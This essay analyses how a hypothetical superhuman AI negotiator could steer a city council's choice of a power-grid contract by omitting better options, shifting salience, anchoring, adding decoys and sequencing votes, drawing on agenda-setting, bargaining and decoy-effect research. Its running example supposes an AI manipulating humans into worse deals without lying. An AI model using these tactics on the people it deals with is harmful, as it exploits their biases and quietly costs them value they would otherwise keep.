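# How a superhuman AI negotiator could shape the options, anchors and consequences that humans consider

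## What is a negotiator doing when it shapes the options?

Negotiation is the search for an agreement that every party prefers to having none. Most advice about it concerns what people say to each other, such as their arguments, promises and bluffs. Political scientists have also long studied who sets the agenda. Whoever does so can gain a great deal without lying or threatening, because the others choose only from the options they see. An AI far more capable than the people it bargains with might have an unusual amount of this power.

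Suppose an AI negotiating for a private operator sends a city council three versions of a thirty-year contract to run the city's power grid. Each would be better for the city than its current arrangement. Staff read all three, and the council debates them in public and picks one. Every statement in the drafts is true, and the council could have rejected all three. It is hard to identify a step that went wrong, but there may have been a fourth version, worth far more to the city, that the council never saw.

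### The terms of bargaining

A party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if it walks away. For the city, this is the present arrangement. A party's reservation price is the worst price it would still accept, where signing and walking away are equally good. In *reservation point*, the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School gives the example of a job candidate who would accept between $70,000 and $80,000 a year and an employer willing to pay between $65,000 and $75,000. The candidate's reservation price is $70,000 and the employer's is $75,000. The zone of possible agreement lies between the two and contains the deals that both prefer to walking away.

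Suppose they settle on $71,000. The candidate is then $1,000 better off than at the point of indifference, and the employer is $4,000 better off. These gains are their surpluses. The joint surplus is $5,000, and the candidate gets 20% of it. Both sides gain from any salary inside the zone, but they still have good reason to care which one they agree on.

Most contracts have more terms than a price. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of business-school bargaining exercises for AI systems, give definitions that cover the general case. Each party puts a value on every possible agreement; its surplus is that value minus the value of its BATNA; the "total pie" is the sum of the surpluses, and a party's share is its surplus divided by the pie. They count a deal as inside the zone only if each party strictly gains, since someone who gains nothing may well prefer to avoid the risk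 and effort of signing. They also separate creating value, which makes the pie bigger, from claiming it, which moves the shares. (Present systems can already claim: in a pure price exercise OpenAI's GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie on average against trained students.)

The same terms apply to the grid. The figures below are illustrative. They are in millions of dollars over thirty years, relative to the present arrangement, so walking away is worth 0 to the city. "Lock-in" is what the contract will cost the city in its later decades, when leaving is expensive and the city's needs have changed.

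| Contract | Savings | Lock-in cost | True value to the city | Perceived value | Gain to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 85 |
| D (not offered) | 65 | 5 | 60 | 62.5 | 40 |

In every row, the city's true value and the operator's gain add up to 100. The contracts waste nothing and differ only in how they split that total. The council picks C.

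### A model of the choice

Let *X* be the set of all possible deals and *M* the menu, the few deals that the AI puts forward. Each deal *x* has a true value to the human side, *V(x)*, which is what it will actually be worth, and a perceived value, *V′(x)*, which is what it seems worth on the day of the vote. Walking away likewise has a true value *b* and a perceived value *b′*. The human side signs the deal in *M* with the highest *V′* if that value is above *b′*, and otherwise walks away. The AI anticipates this and chooses both the menu and its presentation so that the resulting choice benefits its operator as much as possible.

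This rule is crude because it leaves out counter-offers and rival bidders and treats a council as a single decision-maker. But it separates two ways of losing: the best deal may be missing from *M*, or *V′* may differ from *V*.

The difference matters because the first kind of loss is limited. If the council perceives every value correctly, it will never sign anything worse than its BATNA, however the AI picks the menu, so the most it can lose is the whole surplus. Mistaken perceptions remove that limit. Suppose a contract has savings of 25 and a lock-in cost of 30, leaving the city 5 worse off. A council that gave the lock-in only half its weight would value the contract at 10 and would sign if it were the only one on offer. Negotiation teachers call this error the "agreement trap", which the Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* describes as the tendency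 to accept a deal worse than one's BATNA.

A proposer has three levers on the choice.

The menu acts on *M*. With all four contracts in view and correct perceptions, the council would take D and gain 60. Without D, the best it can do is B, at 20. Leaving one contract off the list has cost the city 40. (How much a proposer can extract in this way depends on the rules about who may propose and amend.)

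Salience, or how strongly a consequence draws attention, changes the perceived value, *V′*. One can write the true value of a deal as the sum of its consequences, good and bad, and the perceived value as the same sum with a weight on each consequence. The weight is 1 if people fully take the consequence into account and 0 if they overlook it. The perceived values in the table give savings a weight of 1 and lock-in a weight of one half, which puts C ahead of B and loses the city another 5. The AI could bring this about without hiding the lock-in clause, for example by presenting household bills first and leaving the clause in its usual place.

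An anchor is a number or proposal that comes early and pulls later estimates towards itself. It affects *V′* or *b′* wherever they rest on guesswork. Suppose the city's staff would have guessed, unprompted, that a good contract saves 65, but the AI opens with version A, which saves 15. If their revised guess lands halfway, they now expect 40, and version C, which saves 45, looks better than expected. A council that still expected 65 might have thought it worth refusing in the hope of a better bid. The halfway point and the weight of one half on lock-in are assumptions made for illustration, and the actual size of these effects would have to be measured.

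### Lies, threats and new goals

The model also helps distinguish the levers from lying. A liar changes *V′* too, but by making false statements about what a deal contains or will do, and the AI in the grid case makes none. The distinction is uncomfortable for salience, since a proposer who puts a ruinous clause on page 300 has said nothing false, yet many people would still call that deceptive. The two still need different remedies, because checking each statement catches a liar but doesn't help a council that has read a true sentence and given it too little thought.

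Someone who makes a threat changes *b* by undertaking to make refusal worse than it would otherwise be. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines power in terms of such threats: A has power over B when the two are in conflict and B complies for fear that A will otherwise take away something B values more than what B would gain by refusing. In the paper's example, a robber who says "your money or your life" and gets the wallet has exercised power. If he has to kill to get it, he has used force, because the victim no longer chooses. The paper classes manipulation with force for the same reason. The grid contract fits neither category, because the council chooses and keeps what it already has if it refuses. On the paper's account that leaves influence, which works without sanctions.

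Finally, a negotiator could change *V* itself by giving people new goals. The political theorist Steven Lukes thought this the most insidious exercise of power. Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power* summarises his view that people subject to power may come to share the preferences of those who hold it, and never notice that their own interests differ. An AI would be doing something like this if it persuaded the council to stop caring about the 2050s, but not if it left the council's goals alone and used them to predict the council's vote.

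William Riker, an American political scientist, called this heresthetic, a word he coined from a Greek root for choosing. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) distinguishes it from rhetoric, which converts people by argument. Heresthetic means "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly." His example is the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which had to decide how to elect a president.

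The first plan had the national legislature choose the president, and the delegates adopted it in committee by eight states to two. Many of them feared "intrigue", meaning that a president would scheme with legislators to win another term, so the plan allowed only a single term of seven years. On 17 July some delegates got the Convention to postpone the question of the term's length and vote first on the ban on a second term. The delegates removed the ban, six to four. James McClurg of Virginia then moved to replace the seven years with tenure "during good behavior", in effect for life. His motion failed, four to six, but it served its purpose by making election by the legislature seem to lead to either repeated intrigue or something close to a monarchy, unless the single term came back. Two days later the delegates reopened the question, and in September they approved the electoral college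 by nine states to two.

Riker is nearly certain that the Convention would have kept the ban if the votes had come in the regular order. Nobody had to change his mind about intrigue, because the sequence used a fear that the delegates already shared. Riker suspects that Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania planned the sequence, but admits that this can't be verified. Morris and his allies also denounced intrigue in speeches all summer, so their rhetoric also contributed to the result, and Riker concedes that one anecdote cannot establish a general law.

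His account of where options come from is more useful here. He sorts the methods of election into three nested sets: those the delegates discussed, the larger set of feasible ones, and the still larger set of possible ones. The last set included a hereditary presidency, which the delegates would not consider on ideological grounds. The discussed set corresponds to *M* and the feasible set to *X*. Riker adds that the discussed set kept changing. A committee put together the winning method only late in the summer, after most of its rivals had failed. Someone can therefore influence the outcome by adding an option to the menu as well as by leaving one out, if the new option suits enough of the people voting.

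Heresthetic also covers the salience lever. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) argues that a government can still get an unpopular measure through by moving the debate to another dimension of the policy, one on which people already hold favourable attitudes. This is hard to distinguish from rhetoric, because a new frame has to be put into words. The test is whether the words ask people to value something new or draw their attention to something they already valued.

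### Keeping matters off the agenda

So far the council has been choosing between contracts. It has not asked whether it should buy the grid and run it itself, or whether anyone should sign a thirty-year contract. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) is about the power to keep such questions from being asked. Bachrach and Baratz were answering political scientists who measured power by seeing who won when a town made decisions. They argued that a party also exercises power when it reinforces values and procedures that keep awkward issues from coming up, so that public debate covers only matters harmless to that party.

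Their disagreement with Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, shows how hard this is to see. A citizens' commission there never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. *Two Faces of Power* argues that the opposite is equally plausible: the commission was so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. Bachrach and Baratz later made the same point about presidents who send Congress only the bills it will pass.

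This makes any quick verdict on the grid unreliable. A council that signs whatever the AI drafts may be controlled by the AI, or the AI may be drafting to please the council, and the record of acceptances would look the same either way. How the surplus is split is better evidence. If the city keeps getting 15 out of 100 when deals worth 60 to it were feasible, the operator has the upper hand. But only someone who knows about D can see this, and the city doesn't know about it.

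*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) makes a related complaint that the theory fails to separate issues someone has covertly suppressed from issues left out by the general drift of a society, and does little to help anyone study either. The complaint is fair. D may be missing because the AI left it off, or because no city has ever written a contract that way. The city loses 40 in both cases, but only the first is the AI's doing. Even then, the AI need not be scheming. *Two Faces of Power* allows for people who dominate without being aware of it, and the model above requires only that the AI pick the menu with the highest payoff.

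### What "superhuman" adds

Human negotiators already use all of these methods. A superhuman negotiator here means an AI that is assumed to outperform the best of them in four respects.

The AI searches more widely. A contract with ten clauses and four possible wordings for each has 1,048,576 versions. A clerk who read one a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to read them all, whereas the AI can compare them all and show the council three. The AI also has a better model of the council, so it can predict *V′* and *b′*, which are roughly how much weight the council will give to lock-in and how bad an offer the council would still take. The AI is also patient. Councils have elections and expiring contracts, and their staff get tired. The AI may lose very little by waiting, although its operator could have impatient investors.

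The last assumption is that the AI is skilled at handling many issues at once, and this one has at least a published argument behind it. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* argues that too many simultaneous issues overwhelm people and limit the value they create, while an AI could handle an enormous number and find the trade-offs quickly. This is a forecast based on computing capacity, with no experiment behind it. Such skill could also help the city to a limited extent. If the AI found contracts worth 150 in total instead of 100 and left the city only a fifth, the city would gain 30, which is more than the best offer on its present menu but half of what D would have brought.

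## How much can a party gain by being the one who makes the proposals?

Assume for now that the human side knows exactly what every deal is worth, so that *V′* equals *V*. The right to make the proposals is still valuable. Its value depends mostly on the rules, such as what happens after a refusal and whether the other side may amend the offer or make a counteroffer. It also depends on whether the human side is one person or a group that votes.

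### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the standard model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with local referendums in mind. An official proposes a school budget, residents vote yes or no, and the law fixes what the district will spend if they vote no. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume he or she wants the largest budget voters will pass.

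Suppose the city and the AI are negotiating how much to increase yearly spending on the grid. The city's ideal increase is $3 million, the AI's operator's is $10 million, and without a deal spending stays at today's level. Each side likes an increase less the further it is from its ideal, in either direction. No increase is $3 million below the city's ideal and a $6 million increase is $3 million above it, so the city will accept anything from 0 to $6 million, assuming it says yes when indifferent. The AI therefore proposes $6 million, the closest to its operator's ideal that the city will accept.

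Now suppose that a refusal triggers an automatic cut, which puts the fallback at −2. Refusing would leave the city 5 away from its ideal of 3, so it will accept anything up to 8, and the AI proposes 8. The city's preferences and the AI's ability are the same as before; only the fallback has changed. In general, for any fallback *q* below 3, the city accepts levels up to 6 − *q*, and the AI proposes the lower of that level and its own ideal of 10.

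| Fallback | City accepts | Result if the city can only say yes or no | City's distance from its ideal: fallback, then result | Result if the city may amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 to 12 | 10 | 9, then 7 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 to 8 | 8 | 5, then 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3, then 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 1, then 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2, then 2 | 5 (the AI proposes nothing) |

If the city has the right to amend, it can replace any proposal from the AI with 3. The fallback then matters only in the last row, where the AI makes no proposal because it prefers the present 5 to the 3 the city would choose. The right to amend is worth 3 to the city when the fallback is 0 and 5 when it is −2. This assumes that the city can write the amendment. The council in the earlier example could not have written contract D as an amendment, because it did not know that D was possible.

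A bad fallback therefore strengthens the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve in a referendum. If it is bad enough, they will approve a new bridge even when every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that "zero-base" budgeting, which would cut a programme's budget to zero unless Congress renewed it, would restrain the agencies that write the budgets.

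Romer and Rosenthal also saw a way to test the model. Oregon let each school district spend a certain amount without asking the voters, under a formula based on what the district had spent in 1916. Districts that spent little in 1916 had a fallback close to zero sixty years later. If the setter model is right, those districts should have ended up with larger budgets than similar districts with a high 1916 base. If rival proposals compete, as in an election between two candidates, the fallback should make no difference and spending should match what the median voter wants. They were still developing the test when they published.

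The table also supports the earlier point that a city which judges values correctly never signs anything worse than its fallback, since the city doesn't end up further from its ideal in any row. But the veto does not guarantee a good fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter cannot control the fallback. An AI that could first push it from 0 to −2 would gain 2, and the veto would then protect the city only against outcomes worse than −2.

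Intelligence helps surprisingly little in this model. A human official who knew the city's ideal and its fallback would also propose 6, and no amount of extra ability would get the AI to 7. A superhuman negotiator could do better than a good human one here only by knowing the other side's preferences more exactly, bargaining for more rounds, or finding sequences of proposals that a person would miss.

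In the textbook analysis, nobody should believe the city if it announces that it will reject anything above 4. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, work through a game in which one player proposes how to share two indivisible units and the other accepts or gets nothing. The second player would like to threaten to reject an even split and hold out for both units, but once the even split is offered, one unit is better than none. When the amount being shared can be divided as finely as the players like, the proposer takes all of it.

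People do not play this way. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining* (2005) report that many experiments end near an even split or a split of two thirds to one third. They attribute this to a taste for fairness and to responders who would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer. This helps the human side, because people's readiness to walk away from a bad split makes their threat to reject it believable. It probably helps less against a proposer that can predict the exact lowest offer they would accept. Rosenthal, who helped invent the setter model, wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its results are best read as what happens when one side holds every procedural advantage.

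### Why a proposer would offer a choice

So far, the AI has known that the city's ideal is 3. Suppose instead that it thinks 3 and 9 are equally likely, and that it values each extra million equally. If it offers only 6, the city accepts in both cases. If it offers only 10, it gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. But if it offers both and lets the city choose, a city with an ideal of 3 takes 6 and a city with an ideal of 9 takes 10, for an average of 8. The city with an ideal of 9 is also better off than if it had been offered only 6, since it ends up 1 away from its ideal instead of 3.

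The trick fails if the two possible ideals are 3 and 5. A city with an ideal of 5 would accept 10 if that were the only proposal, but it much prefers 6, and the AI cannot offer 6 to a city with an ideal of 3 without also offering it to a city with an ideal of 5. Its best plan is to offer only 6. The city with an ideal of 5 then ends up 1 away from its ideal. A fully informed AI would have left it 5 away, so the city gains 4 because the AI does not know its ideal.

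Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, solve the general problem, in which the proposer knows only how likely each of the other side's possible ideals is. If ideals between the status quo and the proposer's own are always less likely the closer they are to the proposer's, the proposer does best to offer every option in that range. A city with an ideal of 3 then gets 3, just as if it had the right to amend. A sufficiently risk-averse proposer offers the same menu whatever the odds. A risk-neutral proposer that thinks the other side probably wants nearly the same thing offers only its own ideal. For many bell-shaped beliefs, the best menu is between these two and contains every option above some minimum.

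So a proposer offers a generous menu because it fears a refusal. Kartik and colleagues find that the proposer offers less choice as it becomes more confident that the two sides want similar things. In one of their numerical examples, the other side's ideal probably lies about 45% of the way from the status quo to the proposer's ideal. As the proposer becomes more certain of this, the lowest option on its menu rises towards 90% of the way, the single offer a fully informed proposer would make. They don't prove that certainty has this effect in general, but the example matches the arithmetic above. It suggests that an AI with an unusually good model of a council would concede unusually little to it.

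It also suggests that the council should be careful about what it reveals. Kartik and colleagues apply their model to a salesperson who decides which products to show, and ask what happens if customers can truthfully say how much they care about quality. Customers reveal nothing in one equilibrium and everything in another, and no customer does better in the second. But revealing a little can help. In one of their cases, the customers who care least about quality disclose only that they belong to that group. The salesperson then shows them cheaper products that they would not otherwise have seen, and no customer is worse off.

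The AI in the earlier example could predict the council's vote, and in this theory a proposer that can do so has no reason to offer more than one contract. It is therefore slightly puzzling that the AI offered three grid contracts. Either it is less sure of the council than it seems, or the other two contracts change how people see the one it wants them to pick.

### When the other side can answer

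Most negotiations allow counter-offers. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two parties who take turns proposing how to split a surplus of 1 until one accepts the other's proposal. Suppose that a share received one round later is worth only a fraction *δ* of the same share today, with *δ* closer to 1 for a more patient party.

Let *x* be the share the AI gets when it proposes and *y* the share the city gets when it proposes. The AI has to leave the city as much as the city could get by refusing and making the next offer, so 1 − *x* = *δ*(city) × *y*. By the same reasoning 1 − *y* = *δ*(AI) × *x*. Solving the two equations gives

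*x* = (1 − *δ*(city)) / (1 − *δ*(AI) × *δ*(city)).

If both have a *δ* of 0.9, whoever opens gets about 53%. If the AI's *δ* is 0.99 and the city's is still 0.9, the AI gets 92% when it opens and 91% when the city does, so the order of play hardly matters and almost all of the advantage comes from patience. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who lose a fixed amount with every round. In that case, an opener who loses less per round than the other side takes the whole surplus, even if the difference is small. An AI can draft a new offer for next to nothing, while a council has to pay its staff and call a meeting. However, if the AI's operator had impatient investors, it would lose some of this advantage.

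Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes show that when only one party may make offers and both lose from delay, that party takes everything, even if it is very impatient. The right to make counter-offers therefore raises the city's share from nothing to 8 or 9% against the patient AI, and to almost half against an AI as patient as the city. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, and neither side loses from delay, whoever makes the final offer takes everything, because that offer is take-it-or-leave-it and both sides anticipate it.

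In the setter model, the fallback determined the whole result. When the parties alternate offers, however, an outside option has no effect if it is worth less to a party than the share that party would get anyway, because the party can't credibly threaten to leave for something worse. A city with a mediocre alternative should therefore care more about getting the right to make counteroffers than about slightly improving its alternative. If it can only accept or reject offers, its alternative is the only thing it can improve.

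### Leading a majority in a circle

A correct veto protects a single person, but that protection does not carry over to a council that decides by majority. Suppose three members must choose among four policies. The present policy is *x*, and each member knows exactly how much he or she likes each policy.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | *x* | *y* | *b* | *a* |
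| Member 2 | *a* | *x* | *y* | *b* |
| Member 3 | *b* | *a* | *x* | *y* |

The AI proposes *a* in place of *x*, and members 2 and 3 vote for it. It then proposes *b* in place of *a*, and members 1 and 3 vote for it. Finally, it proposes *y* in place of *b*, and members 1 and 2 vote for it. The council has moved from *x* to *y* by three honest majority votes, although all three members prefer *x* to *y*.

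Nobody could lead a single consistent person along this path, because someone who prefers *a* to *x*, *b* to *a* and *y* to *b* also prefers *y* to *x*. With a group, a majority can prefer each step even though a majority also prefers *x* to *y*, because different people make up the majority each time.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such cycles are everywhere in an important class of cases. In his model, each policy is a point in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the size of household bills and the length of the contract, and each voter prefers points closer to his or her own ideal. If every point loses to some other point in a majority vote, then a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. Whoever controls the order of voting can therefore start from the present policy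 and finish at any other, including one far from what any voter wants.

The theorem assumes that voters decide each vote without thinking about the next one, and that one party controls the agenda. It does not apply to a single dimension, where the median voter's ideal beats everything else. In two or more dimensions, a point that beats everything else exists only if the voters' ideals are arranged with unusual symmetry. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) later relaxed the assumption about distances. If preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally, the agenda can reach "even Pareto dominated points", meaning outcomes like *y* that everyone likes less than some alternative.

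An outcome that a chair could reach in principle may be hard to reach in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' ideals than away from it, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. Reaching an extreme outcome may take many carefully chosen steps. This is a real obstacle for a human chair. It is less of one for an AI that can search millions of possible sequences, although the committee still has to vote on each step.

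A fixed procedure limits the setter more reliably. Shepsle replied to McKelvey in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) by having the voters settle one dimension at a time. If the council votes first on bills and then on the length of the contract, and each member's view on one does not depend on the other, the median member decides each question and the votes do not cycle. However, the council gives up trades between the two issues.

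### Voters who look ahead

The members in the example were also rather naive. Once they had watched the AI do this a few times, they would ask what a vote would lead to before they cast it. Suppose the AI has to announce its list in advance: *a*, then *b*, then *y*. If the council adopts *b* at the second vote, it will end up with *y*, but a majority prefers *a* to *y*. So the council adopts *a* and stops there.

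The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if voters look ahead, an agenda fixed in advance cannot reach any policy that the status quo "covers". The status quo covers a policy if a majority prefers the status quo to it and everything that beats the status quo also beats that policy. Here *x* covers *y*, since only *a* beats *x* and *a* also beats *y*. If the AI ranks the policies *y*, *b*, *a*, *x* from best to worst, the best it can get with a fixed agenda is *b*, by announcing *b* first and *a* second.

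For a long time this seemed to be the answer to McKelvey. Then *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that the setter announces the list in advance. Instead, the setter picks each proposal after seeing how the last vote went and can make no promises about later ones. The last round is known, and the voters foresee everything. Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter still gets its favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the situation is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer.

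The council's four policies meet this condition when the AI ranks them *y*, *b*, *a*, *x*, and three rounds are enough. It is easiest to see why by starting at the end:

- In the last round the AI proposes the policy it likes best among those that would beat the current one. If *x* is still in place, the result is *a*; if *a* is in place, the result is *b*; if *b* is in place, the result is *y*.
- In the second round, if *x* is still in place, the AI proposes *a*. The members know that accepting leads to *b* and refusing leads to *a*, and a majority prefers *b*. If *a* is already in place, the AI proposes *b*, so that accepting leads to *y* and refusing leads to *b*, and a majority prefers *y*.
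- In the first round the AI proposes *a*. Accepting leads to *y* and refusing leads to *b*. Members 1 and 2 prefer *y* to *b*, so they accept.

The council ends up with *y* again, even though its members now foresee the result. Members 1 and 2 vote yes in every round because they expect *b* if they refuse. Both would rather keep *x*, but no single vote can bring that about.

Ali and colleagues show that policies with three or more dimensions almost always meet this condition, even if the voters largely agree with each other and the setter wants something very different. Any decision that the setter can combine with payments also meets it. Suppose a fund now gives three districts $1 million each and the AI's operator nothing. The AI first proposes to move the third district's $1 million to the operator, minus a token sum for each of the other two districts, which vote in favor. It then takes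 the second district's money in the same way, with the votes of the first district and the third, which has nothing left and so gains from even a token sum. In the last round, the second and third districts outvote the first, and the operator ends up with almost all of the $3 million. Voters who look ahead do no better here. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

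A long contract has far more than three dimensions, which makes this more worrying for a council than the bridge example. With only one or two dimensions, the setter's power usually has limits, but Ali and colleagues point out that it can gain by bringing in a third issue, even one already settled the way it likes. As evidence that procedural power matters in practice, they cite findings that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. These findings fit the theory but don't come close to showing that chairs are dictators.

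The result also depends on rules that a council could change. It fails if any member has a veto, since that member can keep *x* by voting against everything. Requiring all three members to agree would protect *x*, but it would also block many changes that two of them want. Members 1 and 2 could instead agree beforehand to reject all three proposals. In the model, everyone votes separately, and Ali and colleagues leave open how much such a bloc would weaken the setter.

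A deadline also helps the AI. If the council can always reopen the question, the AI gets only *a*. Members will not move from *a* to *b*, because they know that *y* would follow and a majority prefers *a* to *y*. With a known last round, the AI gets *y*. A setter facing a divided group therefore does best with several rounds and a firm end date, and Ali and colleagues note that where no deadline exists, the setter has a reason to invent one.

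## How does the menu on the table change what a person picks?

People compare only the options that come to mind, and their opinion of one option depends partly on what they see next to it. The setter model instead assumes that people know what every deal is worth to them, whatever else is on offer. Under that assumption, a proposer could gain by leaving out a good option but never by adding a bad one, because everyone would ignore it.

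### Options that nobody thinks of

Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person actually weighs. This set overlaps with the menu but may not match it. A council member choosing from a list of twelve contracts may skip the ninth, or may remember that a neighbouring city bought its grid outright and weigh that too. Most possible deals are neither on the menu nor in anyone's memory, so people pass them over without ever weighing them.

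Contract D is an example. Even with its mistaken weights, the council would want D as soon as somebody described it, so whether the city asks for D depends almost entirely on whether anyone thinks of it. Suppose ten people are working on the contract and each has an independent 2% chance of coming up with something like D. The city then has an 18% chance of finding it. The true figure is probably lower, since all ten have spent weeks reading the same three drafts and are likely to miss the same things.

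### Adding an option that nobody wants

Most formal models of choice include a rule called regularity, under which adding an option to a menu can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there. For example, a new beer can take customers from the old beers, but it shouldn't increase the share of customers who choose any one of them.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found a simple way to break the rule. They asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets from menus that described each option by two numbers. On one menu, a six-pack of one beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70, so the choice is a matter of taste. A third beer also costs $1.80 but has a rating of 40, which makes it plainly worse than the first but still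 cheaper than the second. An option like this is called a decoy, and the similar option that beats it is called the target.

Only 2% of choices went to a decoy, yet adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The most effective decoys, which added 13 points, widened the range of the attribute on which the target was weak, as the third beer does for quality. Adding a decoy within the existing range of the target's stronger attribute, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, raised its share by only 4 points.

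One explanation is that a gap of 20 quality points looks smaller when the ratings run from 40 to 70 instead of 50 to 70. But Huber and colleagues found that an even worse decoy, rated 30, worked no better, so this can't be the full explanation. People may also compare options in pairs and favour the target because it easily beats the decoy. The effect was much weaker, at 3 points, when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

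The same trick works in theory for the power grid. Suppose the council is choosing between contracts B and C. It is more careful than before, giving lock-in a weight of 0.8, and narrowly prefers B. The AI then adds contract E, which saves as much as C but has a higher lock-in cost.

| Contract | Savings | Lock-in cost | True value to the city | Gain to the operator | Perceived value without E | Perceived value with E |
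|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 22 | 23 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 15 | 85 | 21 | 24 |
| E | 45 | 40 | 5 | 95 | – | 17 |

The last column assumes that a lock-in cost of 30 looks less alarming beside one of 40, so that the council's weight on lock-in slips from 0.8 to 0.7. That is enough to move it from B to C. The city loses 5 and the operator gains 5, although nobody wanted E. (If the council did pick E by mistake, the operator would be happier still.)

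The weights are invented, but the experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. On a council of nine, a shift of 9 percentage points is less than one vote, so a decoy of average strength could tip a close decision but not a lopsided one.

There is also serious doubt about how often the decoy effect occurs outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found no decoy effect in any of 19 studies where people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one feature of the options without a number. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a half-strength grape drink reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, apparently because it put people off grape in general.

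Frederick and colleagues then changed only how they presented the options. Adding an inferior television as a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when people saw ratings of picture quality, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when they saw photographs. When the researchers repeated this with about 4,000 people, they again found a decoy effect with ratings, but no effect with photographs. In a test with gambles, a decoy doubled the target's share from 14% to 28% when people read the odds as percentages, but had almost no effect when they saw the odds as a shaded part of a wheel.

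This is good news for shoppers, who can usually look at the television, but a council can't sample a thirty-year contract. It will probably compare contracts in a table of savings and costs, where the effect still appears, and the AI may well have drawn up that table. However, Huber and colleagues expected people to find it harder to notice that one option beats another when there are more options or features. A full contract has dozens of features, so a decoy should work best on council members who read only the summary.

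### The safety of the middle

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found that a product tends to gain share when a new option makes it the middle one, even if the new option isn't inferior. This is called the compromise effect. Someone who can't decide whether price or quality matters more can take the middle option and avoid being badly wrong about either.

Simonson argues that both effects occur because people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. A decoy gives them a reason that is hard to dispute. Council members may disagree about how much lock-in matters, but they all have to admit that C is better than E. The argument for the middle option, that it gives some weight to everything, is weaker but still respectable.

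The two effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Justifying choices is part of a council member's job, so public debate could make things worse by drawing the council towards the contract that is easiest to defend.

In the original menu of A, B and C, the middle contract is B, which pays the operator the least. An AI that wanted the council to choose C could drop A and add a contract with savings of 50 and a lock-in cost of 45. C would then be the middle option, though the new contract isn't strictly a decoy, since it saves more than C. Picking the middle is a reasonable habit when many competing sellers have put options on the market, because the range then reveals something about what is available, but the range is much less informative when one party has written every option.

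### Several offers at once

If the operator offers the city three contracts instead of A alone, the council picks C, and the operator gains 85 instead of 90. Adding the other contracts benefits the operator only if the council would have refused A, offered alone, more than about one time in eighteen.

People find it easier to think of a reason to dismiss a single offer than a choice of several, according to Monash Business School's *The art of the deal*. The research behind this claim is the closest experimental evidence on menus in negotiation. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing opening with one package to opening with several of equal value to the proposer.

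To build such a menu, a negotiator gives every possible term a score and looks for packages with roughly equal totals. In an example from Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, London is worth 100 points to the negotiator and New York 50. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator’s Dilemma* describes a manager who offers a job candidate three packages:

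- $100,000 a year, one remote day a week and a three-year contract
- $95,000, one remote day and a two-year contract
- $90,000, two remote days and a one-year contract

The manager would be equally pleased with any of the three. All are tough on remote work, which the manager cares about most.

Leonardelli and colleagues found that proposers did better when they offered a choice of packages. Recipients saw the menu as a more sincere attempt to reach an agreement, and they made less aggressive counter-offers. The packages also act as first offers, which themselves influence the final terms. Joint gains rose too, because several packages are more likely than one to include something that suits the recipient. Proposers also gained a reputation for being cooperative. Offering two packages worked about as well as offering three.

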